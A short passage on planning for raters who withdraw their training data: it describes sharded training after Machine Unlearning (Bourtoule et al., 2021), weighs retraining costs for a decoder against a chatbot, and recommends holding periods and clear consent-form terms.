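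Developers can make it easier for raters to withdraw their data if they plan for it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their outputs. If a decoder consists of 20 such models and each rater's data goes into only one, a withdrawal means retraining only that model. But each model learns from less data, which hurts most when recordings are scarce and noisy.

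Retraining after a rater withdraws is feasible for the decoder but costs far too much for the chatbot. A developer could instead hold recordings for a month before using them, so that raters have time to reconsider, and then use them only to test models or flag doubtful labels. Before the first session, the consent form should state which models the developer would and would not retrain after a withdrawal.
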